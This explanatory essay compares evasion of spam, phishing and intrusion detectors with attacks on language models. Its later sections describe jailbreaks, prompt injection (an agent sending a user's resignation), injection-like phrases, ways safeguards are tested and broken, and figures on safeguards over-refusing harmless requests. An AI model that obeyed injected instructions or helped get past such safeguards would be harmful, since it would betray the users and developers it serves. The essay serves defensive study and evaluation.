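Researchers can study what spammers do by collecting spam. Fawcett was already tracking its vocabulary in 2002, and people who study phishing now have feeds with millions of reported web addresses. There is far less evidence of malicious attacks on image recognition. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. They found no incident that stemmed from the kind of adversarial example that image researchers study, or from any use of gradients. The search doesn't cover incidents added since they presented the work in February 2023.

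Some of this difference may arise because attacks on spam filters are easier to notice. A person who finds an advertisement for pills in their inbox knows that the filter has failed and that somebody wanted it to, whereas a mislabelled photograph looks like an ordinary mistake, and hardly anyone would investigate whether an attacker had caused it. The lack of recorded attacks on image recognition is therefore weaker evidence that they are rare than it seems, although it fits the earlier argument that few people would gain from such an attack.

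### The image-spam episode

Biggio and Roli describe how spammers and email providers responded to each other. By 2005, providers were screening message text with hand-written rules and learned classifiers, while spammers misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones to evade these filters. That year, spammers began to put the whole advertisement in an attached picture. A filter that analyzes only text cannot detect the advertisement, but the recipient sees it on opening the message.

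Spammers sent large amounts of image spam in 2006 and 2007, and defenders quickly developed two countermeasures. One was a list of signatures, short codes computed from known spam pictures to recognise further copies. The other was optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts the words from a picture so that a text filter can check them.

Spammers then covered their pictures with random noise. The noise made each copy slightly different, which defeated signatures that needed an exact match, and made the letters harder for software to read. Biggio and Roli note the irony that the results resembled CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out spammers' own programs. Defenders responded with classifiers that used simple visual properties of the picture instead of its words. The volume of image spam later fell, but Biggio and Roli don't credit the classifiers. Spammers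 kept inventing other tricks and may just have moved on to those.

Reading the words in a picture is a recognition task, and spammers had no reason to interfere with it until spam filters relied on it. The noise they then added was plainly visible, unlike the changes usually studied in image research, because recipients only needed to be able to read the offer.

Biggio and Roli call this pattern a reactive arms race. The attacker studies the current defence and finds a way around it, the defender studies the new attack and builds a countermeasure, and the cycle repeats. A defender who works this way is never ready for a new kind of attack. Biggio and Roli recommend a proactive approach, in which the designer identifies threats before release, simulates the attacks, adds countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats the process.

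A proactive designer in 2004 might well have asked how an advertisement could reach a reader without any text in the message, but deciding what to do about picture spam would have been harder. OCR takes computing time, and running it on every attachment in 2004 would have caught almost nothing. A sensible compromise would have been to build and test the OCR stage but leave it switched off until picture spam appeared. Simulation also covers only the attacks the designer thinks of. Spam filter designers can later compare the simulated attacks with real ones, but designers of photo libraries usually have no real attacks to use for comparison.

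### Phishing pages in the field

A phishing page imitates the website of a familiar organisation, such as a bank or shop, to steal passwords or other private data. After searching the incident database, Apruzzese and colleagues asked a cybersecurity company for data from its deployed deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand.

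The researchers examined the phishing pages among these samples to see what had confused the detector. The vast majority were different from anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, phishers had used techniques that Apruzzese and colleagues say have been known for decades. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* comes with screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

On their poster, Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted. The figure of 9,000 therefore roughly measures how much unfamiliar material a detector receives in a month. Later work has wrongly described it as a count of deliberate evasions.

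Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, explain how such a detector works at a security company they call Sigma. Sigma stores pictures of the genuine pages of well-known brands and compares each new page with them:

- If the page is identical to a genuine one, the detector treats it as harmless, though other checks may follow.
- If it closely resembles a brand's page without being identical, the detector marks it as phishing.
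- If it resembles no brand much, the detector treats it as harmless.
- If the resemblance falls in between, the page goes into a queue for staff to inspect, and Sigma uses these difficult cases to improve the detector.

Under the third rule, a phishing page that looks less like PayPal is more likely to get past the detector but less likely to fool PayPal's customers. The payload here is the deception, so an attacker who changes the page too much makes the attack fail.

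Draganovic and colleagues tested how well such pages deceive people. Sigma gave them hundreds of confirmed phishing pages from the in-between group, most of them poorly made. They showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing, and asked whether the pages looked like the real websites. Some well-made pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, but most people easily spotted others. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) states more generally that getting past the detector is necessary for a phishing page to succeed, but not sufficient. Counting a detector's misses therefore overstates the harm. The questionnaire may understate it, however, because asking people whether a page looks genuine prompts them to look more closely than most would at a login screen.

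Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They took 15.7 million reported phishing addresses from July 2021 to July 2023, but their crawler could open only 6.1 million of the pages because many servers had shut down or stopped responding. After cleaning the data and limiting the number of near-identical pages, they had 451,514 phishing pages imitating 270 brands. They retrained seven published detectors on the same lists of brands and ran them on these pages.

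The detectors did worse than on the cleaner datasets their developers had used, a drop of 20.7% according to the paper. One of them, PhishZoo, detected 78% of phishing pages but also flagged 93% of legitimate ones. Some failures had little to do with attackers. When companies redesign their logos and pages, a detector's fixed list of brand images becomes outdated.

Ji and colleagues also examined 6,000 failures by hand. They identified three main ways in which pages got past the detectors:

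- **Breaking a step in the process.** Some detectors look for a login form, so a page without one never reaches the later checks.
- **Resembling something harmless.** The logo or screenshot comes out close to a legitimate one in the numbers that the model reads.
- **Simple visual changes.** The phisher recolours the logo, removes it, or writes "FACEBOOK" in capitals and a different font.

The phishers had probably never heard of most of these research detectors. A page with no logo may be an attempt to evade some other company's detector, or its author may have been careless. The study is good evidence of what real phishing pages look like and which ones a detector would miss, but it can't show what the phishers intended.

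Researchers can also find evasive phishing through reports from the people who received it. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues analysed messages that staff at five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every layer of the companies' defences. To study them, the researchers had to build a tool that could overcome cloaking, in which a website shows its phishing page to victims and something innocent to security software. Cloaking prevents a classifier from seeing the phishing page, rather than causing it to misclassify that page. This sample is incomplete too, since it leaves out every message that the recipients believed.

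### What surrounds the model

An experiment on a classifier usually ends when the classifier gives the wrong answer, but in a deployed system, spam that fools one layer may still be stopped by another. Facebook's spam detection system, another case that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. If each layer stopped 80% of the spam that reached it, only 0.16% would get through all four. But spam that has passed one layer is probably better disguised than average, so the later layers may stop a smaller share.

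The system's response combines several layers and is delayed. A spammer whose post disappears an hour later can't tell which layer caught it, or even whether a learned model was involved. The laboratory search methods would get very little feedback here.

The third case is a 2021 contest described in CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021). Contestants had to alter phishing pages so that a detector missed them but they still looked the same in a browser. The detector read only the HTML, the code that describes a page. The ranking favored teams that used fewer queries. The winners used 320 and were the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of the field.

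A phisher whose page will be online for only a few hours might prefer the third-placed team's approach. Counting flagged queries separately would not settle the matter, because neither count includes people's time. Konstantin Berlin, head of Sophos AI, made a similar point in a tweet that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He wrote that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that can produce varied attacks without an obvious common mark, not the optimisation.

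Researchers rarely measure such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and those three included only expenses. Seventy-eight covered only deep learning, although Facebook's system and others like it also use simpler methods.

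The paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports, as Apruzzese and colleagues admit. They found no sign that phishers use gradients, but they can't prove that none do. A phisher might stretch a logo because a calculation showed that this change would work best, or because it had worked last time, and the finished page could look the same. They call for research into forensic methods that could distinguish the two cases.

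Whether an attacker has gradients may not matter much to a defender. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker without them could make random changes and keep the best, and they found that the gradient mainly helps choose which parts of the file to change. The search is slower without it but still possible, as the blind search for evasive PDF files showed.

### Network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detection system watches traffic for signs of a break-in. It exists only because of attackers, yet the attacks that researchers most often simulate are unrealistic for it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) gives three reasons: real attackers can't see a deployed model's gradients, outsiders can't query a system that was never meant to answer them, and the features depend heavily on one another.

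An example illustrates the last reason. Suppose a connection sends 10 packets totaling 5,000 bytes, an average of 500 bytes per packet, and the detector would score an average of 300 as less suspicious. The intruder can reach that average by adding 10 packets of 100 bytes each (6,000/20 = 300), but this also doubles the number of packets, increases the total bytes by a fifth, and probably makes the connection last longer. As with Android apps, a gradient attack that ignores such side effects may produce a combination of feature values that can't exist.

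The paper argues that the most practical attacks are blind. The intruder makes some simple change to the traffic, without knowing or querying the model, and hopes to evade detection. If so, defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit for the resources they require. This argument also supports the paper's own less resource-intensive approach, but the reasoning is sound for an ordinary intruder. It is less convincing for one who has already stolen the model or works for the company that runs it.

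*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion and criticizes earlier reviews for ignoring how modern models change over time. An intruder who spends a month preparing an attack may face a different model by the time the attack is ready.

The agreement between the two papers is weaker support than it seems, because both rely on work by Apruzzese and co-authors for the statement that nobody has caught a real attacker using gradients, and neither adds new observations. The impracticality of gradient attacks also doesn't mean that intrusion detectors work well, since an intruder who can evade one with a blind change doesn't need gradients.

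### Fraud and the cost of an error

A rare attack may still justify an expensive defence if each success costs enough. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a hardened one of accuracy A − z. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, and their equation has the hardened model err on attacks only as often as on anything else. If a fraction p of all inputs are attacks, an ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ, the two models are equally good when

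cₐ × p × (A − z) = cₙ × (1 − p) × z.

With equal costs, this reduces to z = A × p. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

Fraud changes the result because an attack rarely costs the same as an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that wrongly approves a loan. An honest borrower may repay it or be ordered to by a court, but a criminal may have already moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. If the criminal's loan costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the bank can give up as much as 8.7 points or so of accuracy for a hardened model. If attacks are also ten times rarer, the limit falls back to about 0.94 points. These figures are too favourable to the hardened model, because no known defence stops attacks as reliably as the calculation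 assumes, and they leave out the cost of building it.

The formula also requires a value for p, which a bank may not know. Raff and colleagues suggest estimating an upper limit by auditing a random sample of decisions. If reviewers check 3,000 decisions and find no attacks, the bank can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of decisions. This limit covers only attacks the reviewers can recognise, and a competent fraudster's application looks like a legitimate one.

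### Eight publicised attacks

Raff and colleagues also reviewed attacks described as real-world cases. They started with the case studies in ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE, and removed those with no other detailed account and those that people carried out without an algorithm. They then added well-known attacks from research papers that claimed to be practical, for a total of eight cases.

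Each case was checked for six features that would limit the risk. The attacker might have an easier way to reach the same goal, or might not reach it even if the attack worked. Ordinary measures outside machine learning might largely prevent the attack. The attack might have happened only in an academic setting, or academics might have carried it out on a realistic system without malice. A third party might have found the weakness and reported it to the company, which fixed it.

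| Case | Who was behind it | What would reduce the risk, according to Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that evades Cylance's antivirus program by including text from its list of approved software | Outside researchers, who reported it | A robust model |
| Copying a translation service by sending it sentences | Academics | Little needed, since copying every language pair would take over 5,000 repetitions |
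| Leaked training data and code from a face recognition service | Outsiders found a badly configured server | Basic security, offline storage of the original data, and answers limited to "match" or "no match" |
| A printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | Academics | Cropping out the patch, or a person who notices it |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter with the help of an imitation model | Outside researchers, who reported it | Nothing further, since other parts of the system still worked |
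| Fraudulent invoices to a Chinese government tax office | Criminals | Registration in person, fingerprints or cryptographic keys |
| Copying of Google's search results by Bing | Microsoft, according to Google; Microsoft denied it | Nothing |
| A sound that fools a voice-based identity check | Academics | Accepting calls only from registered devices |

The tax office case is the only one of the eight in which criminals caused a documented loss. They stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to make the faces move when the system required a response, and obtained $77 million. The system used face recognition to check identities, so it had an inherent attacker, much like the checkpoint discussed earlier. None of the eight cases is a malicious attack on a model that only names what is in a picture.

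The Cylance case repeated the good-word attack that Lowd and Meek had described for spam some fifteen years earlier. Ordinary controls helped less here than in the other cases, because anyone could buy the program and study it at home. Raff and colleagues list non-negative weights among the possible defences. Raff has an interest in that method as one of its inventors, but the recommendation agrees with the experimental results on malware.

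The review can't measure how common attacks are, because Raff and colleagues excluded attacks that didn't use an algorithm, the kind phishers seem to use most. They left out the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to post racist messages, for this reason. They also relied on their own judgement about what would have prevented each attack, and nobody has tested most of these remedies against the attackers in question.

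### Controls outside the model

Several of the remedies make it harder to submit inputs. A service can require a credit card or an access key, or it can cap the number of queries per account, which makes a search that needs thousands of trials slow or expensive. An email provider has fewer such options because it can restrict its own customers but has to accept mail from strangers.

Other controls use information that the model doesn't have. Raff and colleagues describe a customer of a translation service who appears to live in France but requests translations between many pairs of languages, none including French. No single query is suspicious, but the pattern suggests that somebody is copying the service. A voice check is also harder to fool if the call has to come from a registered phone.

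Human review works best when people see only a small part of the traffic. Sigma's staff review pages with mid-range confidence scores, where their judgement adds most. A phisher who makes a page different enough to receive a low score avoids review, so a company would also need to inspect a random sample of the pages the detector let through.

Retraining can also help, because an attack built for last quarter's model may fail against this quarter's. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with complete knowledge. A new model leaves attackers with similarly imperfect knowledge until they have studied it. A spammer who makes the same simple change against every filter loses much less from retraining, because the change doesn't depend on a particular model.

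All of these controls have drawbacks. Customers dislike extra steps, reviewers need salaries, and every new rule can block legitimate users. But a company can often estimate these drawbacks in advance, and none of the controls makes the model itself less accurate.

### When cheap attacks stop working

Raff and colleagues raise the objection to their own advice that attackers may avoid sophisticated methods only because simple ones still succeed. If a company keeps improving its ordinary security and the accuracy of its models, attacking the models will eventually become the easiest way in. They therefore want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, and they consider it a present concern for governments, banks and firms whose models become part of other firms' products.

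The image-spam episode supports the objection. Spammers added noise to their pictures only after defenders had found ways to recognise the clean ones. They could have done so earlier but had no reason to. A survey of spam in early 2005 would have found hardly any noisy pictures, and its readers could easily have concluded that spammers had no use for them.

The phishing studies suggest that attackers, at least in that field, won't turn to gradient attacks for a long time. Detectors have improved a great deal, yet phishers in 2022 were still evading a commercial one with tricks that were decades old. A defender who blocks one simple trick often leaves others available, and the next simplest is usually still easier than a gradient attack.

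Sophisticated attacks can also become cheaper without any change in the defences. Biggio and Roli mention phishing kits, programs that automatically break into vulnerable websites and hide phishing pages there. These kits made large-scale attacks practical for people who couldn't have written the software themselves. If somebody sold a similar kit that used a model to disguise pages, buyers wouldn't need to understand gradients. Defenders should track the difference in cost between simple and sophisticated attacks, because once it shrinks, attackers' past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do next.

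### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build or run learning systems suggest that most have not made adversarial attacks a priority. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and co-authors in which only 6 of 28 companies, drawn from 11 industries, were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Citing two other studies, they add that most practitioners are completely unfamiliar with the subject.

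Kathrin Grosse and co-authors surveyed practitioners about the security of machine learning, and Grosse presented the results at a research seminar in Germany in July 2022. When asked whether they secured their systems, one practitioner replied "Why do so?", which became the title of the survey paper. Industry participants at the seminar repeatedly remarked that "real attackers guess", and these conversations led Apruzzese and colleagues to write their paper.

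The reply "Why do so?" could come from careful thought or from ignorance. A company that sorts its own photographs has little reason to spend money on robustness, and its engineers may have thought the matter through. Someone who has never heard of evasion attacks might give the same reply about a fraud detector. Given the finding that many practitioners don't know the subject, ignorance probably explains at least some of the answers.

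These figures don't show whether people who run spam filters or malware detectors answer differently from people who run recognition systems. The count of 6 out of 28 combines eleven industries, and industry is a poor substitute for task, since a bank may use one model to detect fraud and another to read handwriting. The two groups may also understand the question differently. An engineer who updates a spam filter every day in response to new tricks is defending a model against attackers, but may call this maintenance and say in a survey that the company does no work on adversarial machine learning.

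### What companies choose to disclose

Most of the detailed evidence about deployed systems comes from companies that agreed to share it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* had one co-author at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and two at Norton, a security firm. A company identified only as Sigma gave Draganovic and colleagues its phishing pages under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can't check what such companies left out, and publishing a list of the attacks that got through is much riskier for a company than describing a defence with four layers.

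The commercial study also drew its phishing pages from a queue of pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. A page that it confidently classified as harmless would never have entered the queue, which is the result a skilled attacker would aim for. Phishers could therefore have been using gradient attacks that the study missed. To find out, a company would have to have people examine a random sample of the pages that its detector had passed with high confidence. Nearly all of those pages would be harmless, so the sample might have to be very large to contain a single attack.

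## How language-model safeguards fit the distinction

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed set of answers, whereas a language model writes text in response to text. People use the same model to draft letters, write software and ask about chemistry. Developers worry about two kinds of attack on it. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in text the model will read while working for the user, such as a web page or email.

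### Which safeguards are detection tasks

Many developers run a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests. This is a detection task, since a filter for ransomware requests would have nothing to find if nobody wanted to extort money. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the classifiers that screen computer-security requests to Claude Fable 5. They distinguish four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws. Dual-use requests, which both attackers and defenders make, fall in between. A consultant hired by a company to break into its own network asks for the same help as a criminal. As with spam, the words alone don't determine the label, which here depends on who is asking and on whose authority.

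Carrying out a user's instructions would be a task even without attackers, so by the same test it belongs with image recognition. Even if everyone were honest, a model summarising an email would have to report the request "please send the figures by Friday" rather than obey it. Prompt injection exploits mistakes in that task.

A developer can also add a detector for injected instructions, which is again a detection task with the usual false positives. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes one called PIGuard, whose developers released it with a set of harmless prompts containing words that are common in injections. For example, a colleague who writes "ignore my previous message" is probably correcting a mistake. The distinction classifies safeguards better than attacks, because a developer can respond to the same injection with either kind of safeguard.

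### One goal for each input, or one for all of them

In their position paper, a 2025 preprint that appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. Part of their argument concerns what the developer wants to guarantee. For an image x with true label y(x), the goal is

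f(x′) = y(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

For a language model, let H be the set of harmful outputs. The goal is then

f(x) ∉ H for every x.

In image recognition, the attacker's goal depends on the input, since "cat" is right for one picture and wrong for another. The attack needs a limit on how much the picture can change, because a large enough change alters the correct answer. An attacker trying to get harmful output from a language model has the same goal for every input. Working instructions for a nerve agent are harmful whatever the user typed, so the attacker does not have to stay close to any original text, and researchers almost always let the attacker submit any text.

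They could still limit, for example, how many words an attacker adds to a fixed request. But unlike a limit on pixel changes, such a limit doesn't approximate anything the developer cares about.

However, spammers have no limit either, so a request filter is an ordinary detection task in this respect. The larger change is that nobody has formally defined H, whereas anyone can tell whether a spam message got through.

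Attackers may also have more useful options against a language model than against an image classifier. Someone who wants forbidden information from a language model may be willing to alter the model, even if this damages its other abilities, while someone with a copy of an image classifier gains nothing by retraining it to make mistakes. Some researchers therefore try to build language models that resist retraining as well as hostile inputs.

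### What counts as a success

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but to judge a jailbreak, somebody has to decide whether the answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that people without expertise struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. A harmful answer also isn't always a meaningful failure. For example, a user who pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing from the answer.

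Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks in computer security measures what the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily attackers could learn the technique. If the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the other three factors don't matter.

One of Anthropic's examples concerns Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have been dangerous if it had found the flaw before anyone else could. A model that finds it today gives an attacker nothing, because every scanner already detects it, so the same output gets a different score. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had proposed a similar rating system. On such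 a scale, a collection of forbidden answers goes out of date as public tools improve. A spammer, by contrast, succeeds when an advertisement is delivered, regardless of what other spammers can do.

Success is usually clearer for prompt injection, since the model either did what the attacker wanted, such as sending money, or didn't. But a fair test needs a realistic setting with working tools, and building one takes a lot of work. Many researchers simulate the setting instead and use another language model to judge what happened.

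### Searching for attacks and measuring progress

Researchers attacking an image classifier can use its gradient to guide an automated search, and such searches find worse failures than people do. Automated search is harder with language models because text can't be varied smoothly and no formula measures harm. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found stronger attacks on these models than automated methods did. A defender therefore can't run a standard search and treat the result as close to the worst case. Developers mostly train their models against attacks they already know.

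Automated searches have since improved. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained to look for injections against the company's browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on them for the user. The search found attack strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI does not say how many, and the search used internal information that outsiders lack. The result is good evidence that automated search can add to human testing, but not that it finds the worst case.

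Scoring introduces further errors. Early studies searched the answer for set phrases, and some studies still do. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a keyword check recorded a refusal when the model had answered a harmless question about pineapples joining political parties. Many researchers now use a language model as the judge, but a defence may miss the same harmful answers as the judge. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge detects 80 of them. A filter that works the same way blocks those 80 and lets the other 20 through. The judge classifies those 20 as harmless, so the filter gets a perfect score.

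Researchers must also measure how much a safeguard hinders ordinary users, because a model could avoid all harmful answers just by refusing every request. The Jev study tested a request filter on 720 prompts labelled harmful. The filter reduced the share that the model answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but it also blocked 24 prompts from a set of safe ones. Like a test of a spam filter on old spam, this test used fixed lists of prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the filter handles attackers who change their prompts to get past it.

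*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) uses a harder test, with harmful requests reworded to look harmless and harmless ones reworded to look harmful. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, Latent Guard, a detector that reads the model's internal signals, caught only 23% of the harmful requests. A simple classifier trained on numerical summaries of the text caught 33%, about as many as the model itself refused. Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate is the right method for a detection task, because otherwise a detector can look better just by blocking more. Lowd and Meek did the same with their spam filters.

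Comparisons over time are difficult because companies update their models without announcing every change, so two groups that test a model a month apart may have tested different systems. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops benchmarks, wants testers to agree on a classification of attacks before they begin. This would make results easier to compare, although a classification of known attacks may not cover new ones.

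### Is the pessimism justified?

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their position, including that preventing a behaviour everywhere may be simpler than being right in every context. An image classifier must label pictures of guacamole "guacamole" and never give pictures of cats that label, whereas a language model could never explain how to make explosives, whatever the context. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to define what the model must never say or to test whether it complies. Some researchers hope to recognise forbidden behaviour from a model's internal signals, but similar detectors for altered images failed against later attacks.

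The objection has some force for kinds of help with few legitimate uses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that such categories may be easier to defend. AISI found the most progress in safeguards against biological misuse. Misuse in computer security is harder to guard against because context often determines whether a request is legitimate.

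Another objection is that researchers are finally working on the right problem, because small pixel changes were always a stand-in for real attacks, and defending against unbounded attackers looks harder because real security is hard. Rando and colleagues partly accept this. They think demonstrating an attack on a loosely defined problem is worthwhile if the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrower, formally defined problems, and they add that researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving the broader ones.

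That last step is doubtful, because malware detectors with non-negative weights resisted almost every attack that only added content, while small changes to images were still an unsolved problem. The designers succeeded by using a restriction that many real attackers face. A formal problem is more likely to help with language models if it preserves such a restriction.

A third objection is that layers of imperfect safeguards may be enough. Rando and colleagues agree that layers have protected users, but warn that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secret. This warning comes partly from insiders, since two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which builds such systems.

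*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's layered safeguards, in which a first check examines all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, and it needed 3.5% more computation. Testers found about one high-risk vulnerability per 198,000 queries. The trial is strong evidence that layers needn't inconvenience most users. The vulnerability rate is harder to interpret because it depends on how skilled the testers were and how they used their queries.

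Refusals are much more common for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an undefended model refused 8% of 100 such requests. The rate was 26% with a separate guard model and 39% with an added instruction that encouraged refusal. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 0.05%, since most people rarely make such requests. But the security consultant makes them every day, so an average over all traffic understates how often the consultant is refused.

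### Limiting what injected text can do

Developers can defend against prompt injection without having to recognise the attack. Some train the model to separate instructions from other text by obeying only what arrives through a designated channel. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) objects that if this separation works only most of the time, an attacker can search for the exceptions. The alternative is to enforce the separation outside the model.

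*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes splitting the work between an agent that reads the untrusted text but can't act and another that acts without seeing that text. The reading agent may pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. Suppose a user asks for a fix to the most urgent bug in a public list of reports. The reading agent passes on the number 17, which can't contain an order to do something else, and the acting agent works on bug 17.

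The number can still be wrong, because somebody might write a report that makes bug 17 seem more urgent than it is. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that hostile data can mislead an agent even if the agent never follows an outside instruction, and lists a formal definition of the separation as an open problem. Like non-negative weights in a malware detector, the design rules out one class of attack and leaves others possible. It is also less suited to tasks such as replying to an email, where the agent needs more than a number. A request filter can't use this defence, because the suspected attacker is the user whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

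### Test results from 2025 and 2026

Rando and colleagues also accept that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but they see little improvement in the worst case. AISI's results fit both points. By December 2025, its experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, but this took them more than 7 hours on one leading system, compared with 10 minutes on another released six months earlier. Both times are for biological misuse, and AISI found much less progress in other areas.

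More capable models weren't reliably safer. In one public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

Later tests also found large gaps between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that two of four leading models withstood its tests in July 2026, while the safeguards of the other two could each be broken for under $300. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, reports that the share of successful attempts in a public contest in November 2026 ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. For prompt injection, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the success rate within 15 attacks in Gray Swan's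 tests ranged from 2.3% to 94.3%.

These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. A model that withstood one group's tests might still fail against people with more time or money. But the differences between models in the same test are large enough to make it hard to argue that safeguards have no practical effect.

### How far the comparison with spam goes

A company that runs its own model has some of an email provider's advantages. It sees repeated attempts, can close accounts, and can update its safeguards for everyone at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

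Closing accounts can make a safeguard harder to exploit even if it sometimes fails. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker needs about 333 attempts on average. If the company notices every failed attempt and closes an account after ten, the attacker needs about 33 accounts. The true number could be much lower, because real attackers learn from their failures and companies don't notice all of them.

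These advantages disappear in two situations. The author of a prompt injection may have no account with the developer, just as a spammer needs no account with the recipient's email provider. And if the developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run a private copy, and the developer can't monitor attacks on that copy or repair its safeguards.

The costs of errors also differ. A filter should block an input if the probability p that it is bad satisfies

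p > b / (a + b),

where a is the cost of letting a bad input through and b is the cost of blocking a good one. If losing a legitimate email is ten times as bad as delivering spam, the filter should block a message only when p exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If helping with an attack is a thousand times as bad as refusing an innocent question, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Anthropic made a choice of this kind for Claude Fable 5. It widened what it calls the safety margin, a zone of mostly harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

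A spammer whose messages get through 0.3% of the time delivers 3,000 advertisements out of a million, which may not be enough to make a profit. But a person who wants one dangerous piece of information from a language model may need to succeed only once. A single successful prompt injection can also do serious harm. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

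OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and expects that nobody will ever fully solve it. The Decoder, a news site, objects that people can learn to recognise scams, whereas developers have to find a technical fix for prompt injection. Users can still reduce the risk somewhat by following OpenAI's advice to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to check its requests for confirmation. The comparison with spam is only partly reassuring, because an agent with access to a bank account has much less room for error than an email filter. Email remains useful with some spam in it because each message does little harm.

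Delay is also more valuable for language models than in spam filtering. AISI expects that dangerous capabilities will eventually become cheap enough to appear in models without good safeguards. Strong safeguards on today's leading models can postpone this and give governments and companies time to prepare.
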